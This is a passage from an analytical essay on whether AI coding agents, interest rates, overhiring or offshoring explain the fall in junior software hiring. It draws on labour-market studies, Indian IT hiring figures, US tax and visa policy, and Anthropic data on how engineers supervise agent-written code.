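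By contrast, *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, published in Contemporary Economic Policy, found that firms with Copilot were 3 to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, and that entry-level hires drove the increase. The comparison was with similar firms that hadn't adopted Copilot, according to *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, Probabl's interview with one of the researchers. Raymond and Dillon also found slightly higher software employment after adoption when they simply compared firms. But the firms that bought Copilot had already been growing, which makes growth look like an effect of the tool.

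### The case for interest rates

According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, job adverts in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. The fall began around the time of the Federal Reserve's first rate rise and more than six months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have caused it.

Employment of young workers fell later, which Iscenko and Curto Millet explain with an arithmetic example. Suppose a profession has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and stops all hiring for a year without laying anyone off. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues keep ageing into them. A freeze that applied equally to every age would therefore look as though it had mainly hurt young workers.

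They also argue that jobs exposed to AI are especially sensitive to interest rates. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, tested a version of this argument at the Federal Reserve Board. They found that employment growth among coders, people whose jobs involve a lot of programming, had slowed sharply since ChatGPT's release, and that slow growth in the industries employing them did not explain it. Coders' employment still grew, at a little over half its earlier rate, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*. These figures cover coders of all ages. The slowdown could also reflect a correction after overhiring that hit coders harder than their colleagues in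 the same industries.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, the Stanford researchers who ran the ADP payroll study, replied in February. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) found that occupations more exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. But the paper's measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected software.

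They also conceded that, after removing changes that affected a whole firm, young people's employment in exposed jobs fell noticeably only from 2024. They think other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall.

Sweden's central bank began raising rates in April 2022, which allows a similar test there. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.6 million Swedish job adverts. In the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, adverts fell by about 12% relative to other occupations after the rate rise. They fell by roughly another 6% after ChatGPT's release, but that could be due to chance. In jobs people can do from home, which would include most software work, there was practically no further fall.

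Records of everyone employed in Sweden show that by early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers, while employment of workers over 50 had risen 1.3%. Most of the fall came from 2024 onwards. Trends in the two sets of occupations also differed before ChatGPT, but at that time young workers' employment was rising in the most exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones. A later ProMarket article attributes nearly all of the adjustment to reduced hiring. Higher interest rates may therefore explain why Swedish employers advertised fewer jobs, but not why young people's employment fell in the most exposed occupations relative to the others.

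### Where the effect is faint or missing

Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind in Denmark too, but AI may not be the reason. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of AI use to official employment records. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots and workers reported being more productive, yet the study rules out effects larger than 2% on earnings and hours two years after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports the same result for early-career jobs.

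Data on earnings and hours mostly cover people who have jobs, so they would show little about graduates whom nobody hired. Iscenko and Curto Millet stress that Danish workplaces that adopted AI showed no change in how many jobs they created or cut, a finding that is harder to dismiss. But the results run only to about the end of 2024, when the gap in Sweden had just begun to widen quickly.

In Norway, Dennis Facius and Roberto Iacono found effects on young workers too small to distinguish from chance. Iacono says in Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) that it is too early to tell, and that there are hints in the data of harder times for young people trying to enter exposed occupations. Lodefalk and colleagues mention that researchers in Finland found no effect using the method that had shown one in Sweden. It isn't obvious why the two countries differ.

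American household surveys give only weak evidence that AI has reduced the hiring of young workers. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started a new job in exposed occupations, those where Claude does the most work. Since ChatGPT's release, the rate has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, a barely statistically significant fall. It diverged from the rate for unexposed occupations in 2024. Workers over 25 showed no such fall. Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations stayed flat, though that figure excludes graduates who have never had a job. Massenkoff and McCrory note that the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school.

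### Controlling for other causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gap in the ADP records could be due to other causes. They compared employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from November 2022 to June 2026. Then they repeated this with controls, comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect, such as how many of their workers work from home. The ranges below come from their standard errors.

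| Control | Gap between most and least exposed jobs | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, and remote work makes only a little. But Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job adverts, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring.

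Education makes by far the most difference. One reading is that it is a rival cause of the fall. The pandemic disrupted schooling, so recent graduates may be less well prepared, and firms may have become less keen to hire them for reasons unrelated to AI. In that case, the controlled figure of 9.1 points would be the better guide to AI's effect.

Alternatively, jobs that need a degree could be doing worse because AI can do what new graduates know how to do. AI is good at knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is what universities mostly provide. In that case, controlling for education would remove part of AI's own effect, and the 17.9 points estimated without that control would be closer to the truth.

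The data can't settle this, partly because the groups barely overlap in their share of graduates. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35%. But among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which poorer preparation at university can hardly explain. The fall was also steepest in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, with no similar pattern where they use it to help with their own work. But in occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment declined overall and AI exposure made much less difference. Software development is much closer to this group, so the general results may overstate AI's role in it.

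With all three controls, the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant, but its uncertainty range is wide enough to include both no effect and the full 17.9 points.

A correction of pandemic overhiring would explain only part of the fall. By mid-2020, young people's employment in exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen about 30 points, the first 13 of which only reversed that rise. Relative employment was back to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, when a simple correction should have ended, but it kept falling for more than three years. Excluding technology firms or computing occupations also changes the results little.

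This is a good argument that the general pattern isn't an aftereffect of the pandemic. It is weaker for software, because big technology companies were still hiring far more people in 2022 than in 2019, so their hiring had further to fall. Leaving software out of the data also doesn't show how much of software's own fall was due to overhiring.

### Whether AI could have acted so soon

Iscenko and Curto Millet estimate that nearly half of the fall the Stanford study found among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. OpenAI had let other companies build ChatGPT's technology into their own systems only since March of that year, and it didn't launch a version with privacy guarantees for businesses until August. Software teams had access to AI earlier, since GitHub released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. But Copilot then mostly suggested the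 next few lines of code, and firms could hardly have reorganised their teams around it by early 2023.

Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms acted on what they expected AI to do, though they couldn't test this directly. Firms hire juniors expecting several years of work from them, so a firm that thought AI would soon take over that work had reason to cut junior hiring immediately. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors began rising in late 2022, and some prominent firms publicly linked changes in hiring to AI in early 2023. Those statements are weak evidence, because citing AI may sound better to investors than admitting to having hired too many people. If Hosseini and Lichtinger are right, AI caused some of the fall before it could do the work, and hiring could recover at firms that had overestimated it.

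The gap kept widening through 2026, which strengthens the case that AI is a cause, but a cut in hiring during 2022 could still be shrinking the 22-to-25 group in 2026, because workers take up to four years to age out of it. The kept-pace shortfall across exposed occupations reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025 and grew by another four points in the next 11 months. That is about the same pace or slightly slower, even though coding agents improved greatly during those 11 months. If the gap keeps widening after 2026, a 2022 cut will no longer be able to explain it.

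Interest rates and overhiring do not easily explain why junior hiring stayed low. Rates stopped rising and then fell. Raymond and Dillon show that junior hiring usually swings more with the economy than senior hiring does, so junior roles should have led the recovery in software job adverts, but senior roles did. Something is holding back junior hiring in particular. AI is the obvious candidate, though moving junior work abroad would produce much the same pattern in American figures.

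### The share that AI can explain

None of these studies divides the fall in junior software hiring among its causes, so any single percentage for AI is a guess. The ADP comparison of all exposed occupations comes closest to giving a range. If education is a separate cause, the controls leave 8.0 points of the 17.9-point gap, or 45%, to AI and anything else they miss. If AI acts through education, it could account for most of the gap. The uncertainty around the 8.0 points includes zero, and neither estimate is specific to software.

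AI's share of the fall in junior software hiring has probably grown over time. Little of the fall up to mid-2023 can be due to AI doing juniors' work. Higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom better explain that period, though firms' expectations of AI added an unknown amount. The evidence that AI contributed is much stronger from 2024. The Swedish employment records, Massenkoff and McCrory's job-finding rates and the Stanford results with firm-level controls all show young workers falling behind from about that year, and Raymond and Dillon's natural experiment links lower junior hiring to a particular coding tool in 2023 and 2024.

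If nearly half of the total fall to late 2025 happened before mid-2023, AI doing juniors' work probably explains at most slightly more than half of the total, and quite possibly much less.

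## Moving junior software work abroad

Some of the junior jobs missing from American payrolls may have moved to countries where engineers cost less. Firms can contract the work to large Indian companies such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys, which build and maintain software for foreign clients. They can also open their own engineering offices abroad, which in India are called global capability centres (GCCs). Or they can hire individual engineers who work from home abroad, often through a company that handles local payroll and employment law.

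Companies that move junior software work abroad either train the engineers themselves or leave the training to a contractor. A bank with its own centre in Hyderabad, for example, decides how many graduates to hire there and keeps the ones who do well, whereas a bank that uses a contractor lets the contractor decide how many to hire and which to keep.

### How much work has moved

In the year to March 2026, India had 2,117 capability centres with about 2.36 million staff, according to *The GCC Value Orbit* (2026), a report by Nasscom, India's technology trade body, and the consultancy Zinnov. The number of centres had grown by 32% in five years. Staff numbers had risen by about 460,000 from about 1.9 million two years earlier, while American firms were hiring few juniors.

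The increase is large enough that a big movement of junior work could go unnoticed within it. If 50,000 junior software jobs had moved from the United States to Indian centres, they would make up about a ninth of the increase. But the total covers software, finance, human resources and other office work, and doesn't separate juniors from seniors.

The available evidence suggests that juniors are not the main source of growth in the centres' hiring. Business Today (2026) describes a shift from generic technology roles to ones that combine AI engineering with knowledge of a particular industry. Nasscom and Zinnov also found that centres were increasingly filling roles with existing staff instead of recruiting. Both changes would make it harder for new graduates to get hired.

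Remote hires are harder to count, because they are scattered across thousands of employers and many of them work as freelancers.

### The payroll study's check for outsourcing

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP payroll records to test whether outsourcing could explain why young workers' employment has fallen behind in occupations exposed to AI. They separated jobs that people can do from home from jobs that have to be done in a particular place, which are hard to send to another country. Even among the jobs that can't be done from home, young people's employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations. The researchers concluded that outsourcing and remote work can't be the only causes.

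This helps little with software, which people can do almost anywhere. Few jobs that can't be done from home are highly exposed to AI, so the researchers had to merge the two most exposed groups to have enough such jobs to study.

The growth in older developers' employment is more informative because it suggests that firms didn't move whole teams abroad. But they may have moved only the simpler work, which would look the same in American records as giving it to an AI agent.

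### Agents against offshore teams

AI could increase or reduce offshoring. To send a task abroad, a company has to describe it well enough for someone who wasn't part of the original discussion to do it. A task described that well also suits a coding agent, so agents compete with offshore teams for much of the same routine work.

On the other hand, AI removes some of the difficulty of working remotely. A junior in Hyderabad who gets stuck at noon no longer has to wait for colleagues in New York to wake up, because an AI system that has read the code can answer many of the junior's questions. It can also summarise an overnight discussion, or turn a vague request into a specification for the junior to confirm.

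An invented example shows how close the competition could be. An American firm has routine coding that would take a junior 1,000 hours. The firm's senior engineers, who cost $120 an hour, have to help whoever does the work and check the results.

| | Cost of the coding | Senior engineers' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American junior | 1,000 hours at $75 = $75,000 | 150 hours = $18,000 | $93,000 |
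| Offshore junior | 1,000 hours at $25 = $25,000 | 200 hours = $24,000 | $49,000 |
| Coding agent | $10,000 of usage | 250 hours = $30,000 | $40,000 |

The agent is cheapest, but most of its cost is senior engineers' time. If its code takes longer to review than the firm expected, the saving soon goes. The agent and the offshore junior cost the same when the review takes

($49,000 − $10,000) / $120 = 325 hours

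which is only 30% more than the 250 hours in the table. The offshore junior could also catch up if AI made distance less of a problem. If the senior time that the junior needs fell from 200 hours to 125, the two would tie at $40,000.

The American junior costs far more than either of them. Reviewing the agent's work would have to take about 690 hours before the American junior became cheaper than the agent.

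A shortage of senior engineers would change the ranking by making their time more expensive. The agent's cost would rise most, since it uses the most senior time. The agent would fall behind the offshore junior once seniors cost more than $300 an hour, but behind the American junior only above $650. In this example, the shortage would therefore lead firms to train juniors abroad long before it led them to train any at home.

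The table omits what the juniors learn. Either of them would finish the project more capable, which would benefit both this employer and their next one.

### Graduate hiring at TCS and Infosys

Indian contractors have traditionally hired new graduates, known in India as freshers, to do a lot of routine work for foreign clients, so their hiring offers a test of AI's two effects. Fresher hiring should fall if agents are taking over this work and rise if AI is leading clients to send more of it offshore.

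TCS, the largest of them, has been hiring at a fairly steady rate. It took on 42,000 people in the year to March 2025, according to Analytics India Magazine, and 44,000 freshers the following year, according to CIO&Leader's *TCS plans 25,000 fresh graduate hires with cautious growth outlook*. At the start of the current year, it made 25,000 offers and said it would make more only if demand allowed. It had taken on 24,000 by the end of September, based on the quarterly figures in Business Standard's *TCS onboards 10,000 freshers in Q2 FY27; plans to hire on demand* (2026).

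TCS's total staff fell by about 24,000 in the year to March 2026 even though 44,000 freshers joined, so among all other employees, about 68,000 more people left than joined. Large American technology companies, by contrast, have mostly kept experienced engineers and hired fewer graduates.

The departures included a round of nearly 20,000 layoffs. TCS blamed changes in how it delivers projects, not AI, according to People Matters' *TCS makes 25,000 fresher offers*. That may be true, but a contractor also has a reason to play down AI, because clients who thought AI had made the work cheaper would ask for lower prices.

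Infosys has also kept recruiting. It aimed to hire at least 20,000 recent graduates in the year to March 2026, reportedly did so, and has kept the same target for the current year. But its workforce is getting older. People aged 30 and under made up 50.7% of its staff in March 2026, the lowest share in 15 years, according to Outlook Business. Until 2018 the share had always been at least two-thirds. AI may have contributed, but the share can fall without any cut in graduate hiring if fewer people resign, because more employees stay past 30. Outlook Business reports that a sluggish job market has reduced resignations.

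Hiring across the industry has picked up from a low base. Indian contractors resumed campus recruitment in 2025 after a two-year lull, according to Rediff's *Freshers Back in Demand At IT Majors* (2025). The five largest added 16,055 staff between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Das's *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (2026). Layoffs at TCS had held down the 2025 figure, and TCS accounts for more than four-fifths of the 2026 figure. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsights, told Das that this was not a revival. Vasu expects the five firms, which employ over a million people, to add fewer than 30,000 to 40,000 this year, the lowest number in the past decade.

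This doesn't look like a collapse or a boom. AI's two effects may be cancelling out, or both may be small compared with changes in clients' budgets. The figures suggest that America's junior jobs have not moved to these contractors in large numbers, since TCS's intake of graduates grew by only about 2,000 in a year. If the jobs went to India, they more likely went to the capability centres, which have been growing much faster.

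The work also seems to be changing, even though the totals are steady. A recruiter quoted in Rediff's *TCS Makes 25,000 Fresher Offers* (2026) said that TCS was hiring more freshers into a highly skilled category, where salaries start at 800,000 to 1.2 million rupees a year, and that many campuses don't teach the skills it wants. Phil Fersht, who heads the analyst firm HFS Research, expects contractors to recruit fewer people for generic work over the next three to five years. That would make their traditional staffing pyramid, with many juniors under a few seniors, much flatter.

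### Taxes and visas

American policy affects whether a firm hires a junior engineer at home or abroad, or uses an AI agent instead. The most discussed measures are a tax rule on research spending, a fee for work visas and a proposed tax on outsourcing.

**Section 174** of the US tax code governs how quickly a firm can deduct research costs, including software development, from its taxable profit. Firms used to deduct these costs in full in the year they spent the money. From 2022 they had to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and 15 years for work done abroad, with only half a year's share allowed in the first year. For example, a start-up that earned $100,000 in 2022 and spent all of it on one American developer could deduct only $10,000 that year, so it would owe tax on $90,000 of profit that it didn't have. If the developer were abroad, it could deduct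 only $3,333.

Many people in the technology industry blamed this rule for job losses. It did make engineers more expensive in the short run, just as hiring was falling. But it applied to seniors as well as juniors, and it gave firms no reason to move jobs abroad because its terms were harsher for foreign work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that the rule explains their results, since the pattern extends well beyond technology, but it may still have affected software jobs.

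The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law in July 2025, restored the immediate deduction for American work from the 2025 tax year. The deduction for foreign work still has to be spread over 15 years. The tax rules now favour hiring at home, but only slightly, because a firm that hires abroad gets the same deduction later. With a 21% tax rate and 8% interest, the delay costs about 8.5 cents for every dollar spent. It costs roughly $2,100 for the offshore junior in the example, while the American junior costs $44,000 more.

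**The H-1B fee.** The H-1B visa lets American employers bring in skilled foreign workers, many of them software engineers. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new applications. The fee generally doesn't apply to renewals or to foreign students already in the country, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). A firm can therefore still hire a foreign graduate of an American university without paying it.

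Only 85 employers had paid the $100,000 H-1B fee by mid-February 2026, according to a government court filing cited in Best Law Firms' *Court Blocks $100K H-1B Fee*. The White House credits the fee with a 92% drop in H-1B registrations by large outsourcing firms, according to Kulkarni (2026) in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year*. But a drop in registrations doesn't show that Americans got the work. Spread over three years of full-time work, the fee adds about $17 an hour to the cost of an engineer in the United States and nothing to that of the same engineer in India. The New Indian Express reports that the changes are leading some technology companies to expand abroad, including in India.

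A federal judge in Massachusetts struck down the fee in June 2026 as an unlawful tax. In July an appeals court refused to let the government enforce it during the appeal, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, though other federal courts have reached different conclusions. Trump nevertheless extended the fee in September for another year, and the administration has proposed a permanent version of $103,265. Fredrikson, another law firm, doesn't expect a final decision from the appeals court until 2027.

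Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio has proposed a 25% tax on payments to foreigners for services that benefit American consumers. The revenue would pay for training American workers. McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments* (2025) explains the proposal in detail. Senate Democrats blocked an attempt to pass the bill by unanimous consent in September 2025, according to Moreno's office. Moreno reintroduced the *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act* (2025) in October, and it went to the Senate Finance Committee. It had no cosponsor and no companion bill in the House when the accounting firm EisnerAmper reviewed it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

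Even if it became law, the tax might do little for American juniors. In the example, it would add $6,250 to the cost of the offshore junior, bringing the total to $55,250, still far below the American junior's $93,000. The agent would cost less than the offshore junior until its review took about 377 hours, up from 325 without the tax. The tax would have to be 176% to make the offshore junior as expensive as the American one, and the firm would then use the agent instead of either.

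### Senior engineers trained abroad

An engineer who learns the trade in Hyderabad can later supervise AI coding agents for a New York bank from there. If enough engineers do this, the industry could have plenty of senior engineers in the 2030s even if American firms train hardly any.

Capability centres already do some senior work. According to Nasscom-Zinnov findings reported by International Business Times, 64% of the people who lead Indian sites also hold global roles in their companies. About 46% of centres are in the report's two most advanced categories, in which they take on wider responsibility for the business, up from 42% five years earlier. These figures come from organisations that promote the centres, and site leaders are executives, so their global roles are weak evidence of how many engineers can judge a difficult design. A rise of four points in five years is also rather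 slow. Still, 27% of new centres now reach those categories within five years, which once took nearly a decade.

The number of people in training is also large. If only one in ten of the freshers who joined TCS in the year to March 2026 became a capable senior engineer, that would be 4,400 people from one year's hiring at one company. Whether they do depends on the work they get. Someone who spends seven years closing small tickets for a distant client may never learn why the system was designed as it was, because the people who made those decisions work for the client.

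The supply of junior engineers abroad is also vulnerable to AI. In the cost example, the agent competes most directly with the offshore junior, and if Fersht is right about the flattening pyramid, Indian contractors will be training fewer generalists by 2030. Offshoring would then have postponed the industry's shortage by a few years.

For a single country, training engineers abroad is a weaker substitute. Some defence work is open only to citizens with a security clearance, and a government may not want the people who understand its banks and power grid to live under another government's laws. The United States could recruit experienced engineers from abroad when it needed them, as it has for decades, but a firm doing so in 2033 would compete with employers in India for the same people and might have to pay a six-figure fee for each one.

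## What supervising AI-written code requires

Firms will need senior engineers in the 2030s only if AI-written software still needs skilled people to oversee and correct it. The pipeline argument depends on that need continuing, but agents already do some of the overseeing.

### What agents already do

Supervising an agent involves specifying the software, dividing up the work, reading the code, testing it, tracing faults and deciding whether to release the result.

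People still do most of the planning when they code with AI. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and labelled each one as the user's or Claude's. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

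Agents can divide a task among helper agents and combine the results, though people often still plan the larger runs. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives examples from the company, where engineers write specifications for runs with several agents, use one agent to sort requests from others, and have one agent review another's output. So agents also read code, and they routinely write and run tests.

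Coding agents also trace faults. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) and found that 55% used Claude for debugging every day. Agents are less dependable when a fault is hard to reproduce, as with the race condition that Russinovich and Hanselman describe.

Agents can also carry out a release. Deploying, configuring and monitoring software grew from 14% to 21% of Claude Code sessions over the seven months that Anthropic studied. People still decide whether to release, because somebody has to be accountable for the outcome.

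### A fault that passes its tests

In this invented example, an online shop sometimes asks a payment company to charge a customer's card, and the request times out without an answer. A team member asks an agent to make the shop retry automatically.

The agent allows for the danger of charging people twice. Payment companies let a shop attach a key, a unique label, to each payment. If two requests arrive with the same key, the payment company charges the card only once. The agent writes code that works like this:

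```
repeat up to 3 times:
    key = a new unique key
    answer = charge(card, price, key)
    if an answer came back, stop
```

This looks careful, but it creates a new key for every attempt, so the payment company treats each retry as a separate purchase.

The agent's test doesn't reveal the problem. It replaces the payment company with a simple stand-in that ignores the first request and accepts the second. The stand-in records one charge, so the test passes. In real use, the payment company sometimes charges the card and then its answer gets lost on the way back. If the shop takes 200,000 payments a month, 0.5% of them time out, and the charge had gone through in 30% of those cases, the number of customers charged twice each month is at least

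200,000 × 0.005 × 0.3 = 300

To catch this, a reviewer must know that a request may have succeeded even if no reply arrives, and notice that the stand-in fails in only one of the two possible ways. Creating the key before the loop fixes most of the problem, but if the shop's program crashes halfway through and restarts, it will make a new key and might charge the customer again. The agent therefore uses the order number as the key, which never changes.

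But this shop lets customers add items for an hour after paying, and charges for the extras under the same order number. The payment company now recognizes the key from the first charge and doesn't make the second, so the shop sends out the extra items without being paid for them. The new tests pass too, because nobody thought to test an order that changes after payment.

A good AI reviewer might well catch the repeated charges, since engineers have written a great deal about that problem. Catching the problem with the free items requires knowing how this particular shop works. An agent that searches the rest of the shop's code could find the rule for these items if it's written there. But if staff add the items by hand, the rule may not be written down anywhere.

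### How often maintainers would accept the code

Many coding benchmarks count a change as correct if it passes a set of tests, so they could miss either of the shop's faults. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, instead grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

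That is a low score for one of the strongest models available, but maintainers also turn down changes that work, for instance because they are needlessly complicated or repeat something the project already has. The score therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's code is broken. The .NET team's 61% merge rate isn't directly comparable, since Microsoft's engineers chose the tasks and could ask the agent for revisions before deciding whether to merge. Both figures suggest that someone or something still has to separate the changes worth merging from the many that aren't.

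### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) describes what happens when a company hands much of its work to agents. The four researchers, who work for Anthropic, used employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, a staff survey and interviewers' scorecards, and spoke to 17 employees.

By August, the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In research, the ratio was 19 to one. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the researchers added up the hours of all helper agents and assumed a 40-hour week for each employee. An engineer whose agent runs ten helpers for an hour therefore adds at least ten agent hours. The ratio measures how much activity people have to supervise, but is a poor measure of how much useful work the agents finish.

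The researchers also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents produced in a week. They converted the agents' output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. According to Hochstein, the answer was 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours. Working backwards from the reading speed, 424 hours is about 6.4 million words:

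424 × 60 × 250 = 6,360,000

An engineer who read for 40 hours could get through about 9% of that output. Nobody would want to read all of it, since it presumably includes commands, abandoned attempts and code that never reaches a product. But the estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is reasonable for a newspaper and much too fast for checking code. The estimate can't show how much code goes unread at Anthropic, but it does show that engineers have to choose what to read, and they will miss faults if they choose badly.

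Claude spent about 80% of the time in employees' sessions waiting for a person to reply, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Agents are also poor at signalling which requests are urgent, and one engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as anxiously as they would with a cut finger.

Employees have responded by spending more of their effort writing instructions for agents, planning the agents' work and building dashboards to monitor them. The share of Claude sessions devoted to such "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. The researchers used an AI classifier to sort a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries and didn't measure working hours, so some press coverage was wrong to report the figure as 22% of employees' time.

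Despite its volume, agent-written code at Anthropic seems to last about as well as code that people write. Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written code that the same person had added to the same part of the codebase in the same month. They found no difference in how much was deleted within 90 days or in how often engineers reversed a change. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because it concerns code in real use. But engineers may have written the trickiest parts themselves, and the comparison misses faults that nobody noticed within 90 days. Experienced people also supervised the agents' code.

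Supervisors may have more mistakes to find even if agents make no more mistakes per change than people do. The number of changes per engineer at Anthropic has risen about fivefold since December 2025. If 2% of changes contain a serious fault, an engineer who goes from 100 changes to 500 in the same amount of time goes from adding two serious faults to adding ten.

### Whom Anthropic hires

Juniors' share of the company's new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In other departments, the junior share hardly changed. The teams that relied most on Claude began to talk of needing fewer juniors in January 2026, and in April the engineering and research teams gave lower-level hiring less priority. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said that AI had led them to hire fewer people.

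These figures are shares, but the supply of future supervisors depends more on the number of juniors. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that Anthropic tripled in size and still hires more technical staff than before. If a department of 100 people with 21 juniors tripled in size while its junior share fell to 14%, it would have 42 juniors, and any growth above 50% would still increase the number. Anthropic may therefore be training more juniors than it was in early 2025, even though juniors now find it much harder to get hired there relative to seniors.

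Wilmers and colleagues also used an AI classifier to count how often interviewers mentioned different abilities in thousands of scorecards. Mentions of autonomy and judgement have grown relative to mentions of technical domain expertise and implementation ability. Hochstein interprets this to mean that managers trust agents with the well-defined tasks juniors used to do, but don't yet trust them to exercise a senior engineer's judgement. That fits what the managers told the researchers, although the reasons interviewers give on scorecards may differ from their actual reasons.

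Anthropic has a large interest in this, since it sells the agents and was preparing to go public when the study came out. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that the report was "written from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares" and lacked an independent assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it shortsighted to give software work to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, said that job markets exposed to AI had begun to worsen before ChatGPT. Frank was talking about the wider economy, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's account of its own hiring.

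Posada's objection is the most serious one here. Anthropic hasn't released the underlying data, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. Two weeks after the Guardian's article, the research group METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the related question of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It doesn't make up for the missing data, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as the assessment discloses. Still, a company trying to impress investors had little reason to publicise that its agents spend most of a session waiting for people, the finding that best supports the need for supervisors.

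### Whether expertise makes a difference

It would be hard to argue that firms need experts to supervise agents if experts got no better results from them than beginners did. Anthropic's researchers used the same 400,000 Claude Code sessions to test whether experts do better. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task from novice to expert, based on how precise the instructions were, what the user asked it to check, and who tended to correct whom. The researchers then compared sessions from the same month that involved similar kinds of work of similar estimated value.

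| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after hitting trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Verified success means the user seemed to get what they wanted and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or saved code. Novices did much worse than everybody else, but experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. Taken at face value, this weakens the pipeline argument. To direct its agents, a firm might need only people with a working knowledge of the subject, which they can acquire in much less than seven years.

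However, the study can't detect the faults that deep expertise seems most useful for catching. The shop's double-charging code would count as a verified success, because its tests passed and the team member saved it. An expert who noticed the problem and spent another hour on it would get the same score as a novice who noticed nothing. Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't see what happened to the code afterwards. The ratings could also exaggerate the value of expertise, since a user whose session goes badly may look less expert as a result.

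This expertise often wasn't in programming. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce and spotting a mistake in how it closed the month's books. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. This makes it less obvious that supervisors have to come from junior engineering jobs. But the accountant was checking the script against rules that accountants know, and would find it much harder to tell whether it would leak customers' data or fail when two people ran it at once.

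Domain expertise probably means different things in the Claude Code study, where it helps, and to Anthropic's hiring managers, who have come to care less about it. The managers' "technical domain expertise" seems to mean command of a particular technology, which an agent can supply. In the study, expertise meant understanding the problem well enough to give precise instructions and notice errors, which is closer to what the managers call judgement.

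Anthropic's 2025 survey of its engineers and researchers is less rigorous but gives a better idea of what experts contribute. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude. They preferred to hand over tasks that were easy to check, such as small self-contained pieces, or code they would soon throw away. One of the 53 interviewed, a security engineer, described a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way". It resembled what a very talented junior might suggest, and people without experience wouldn't have seen the problem.

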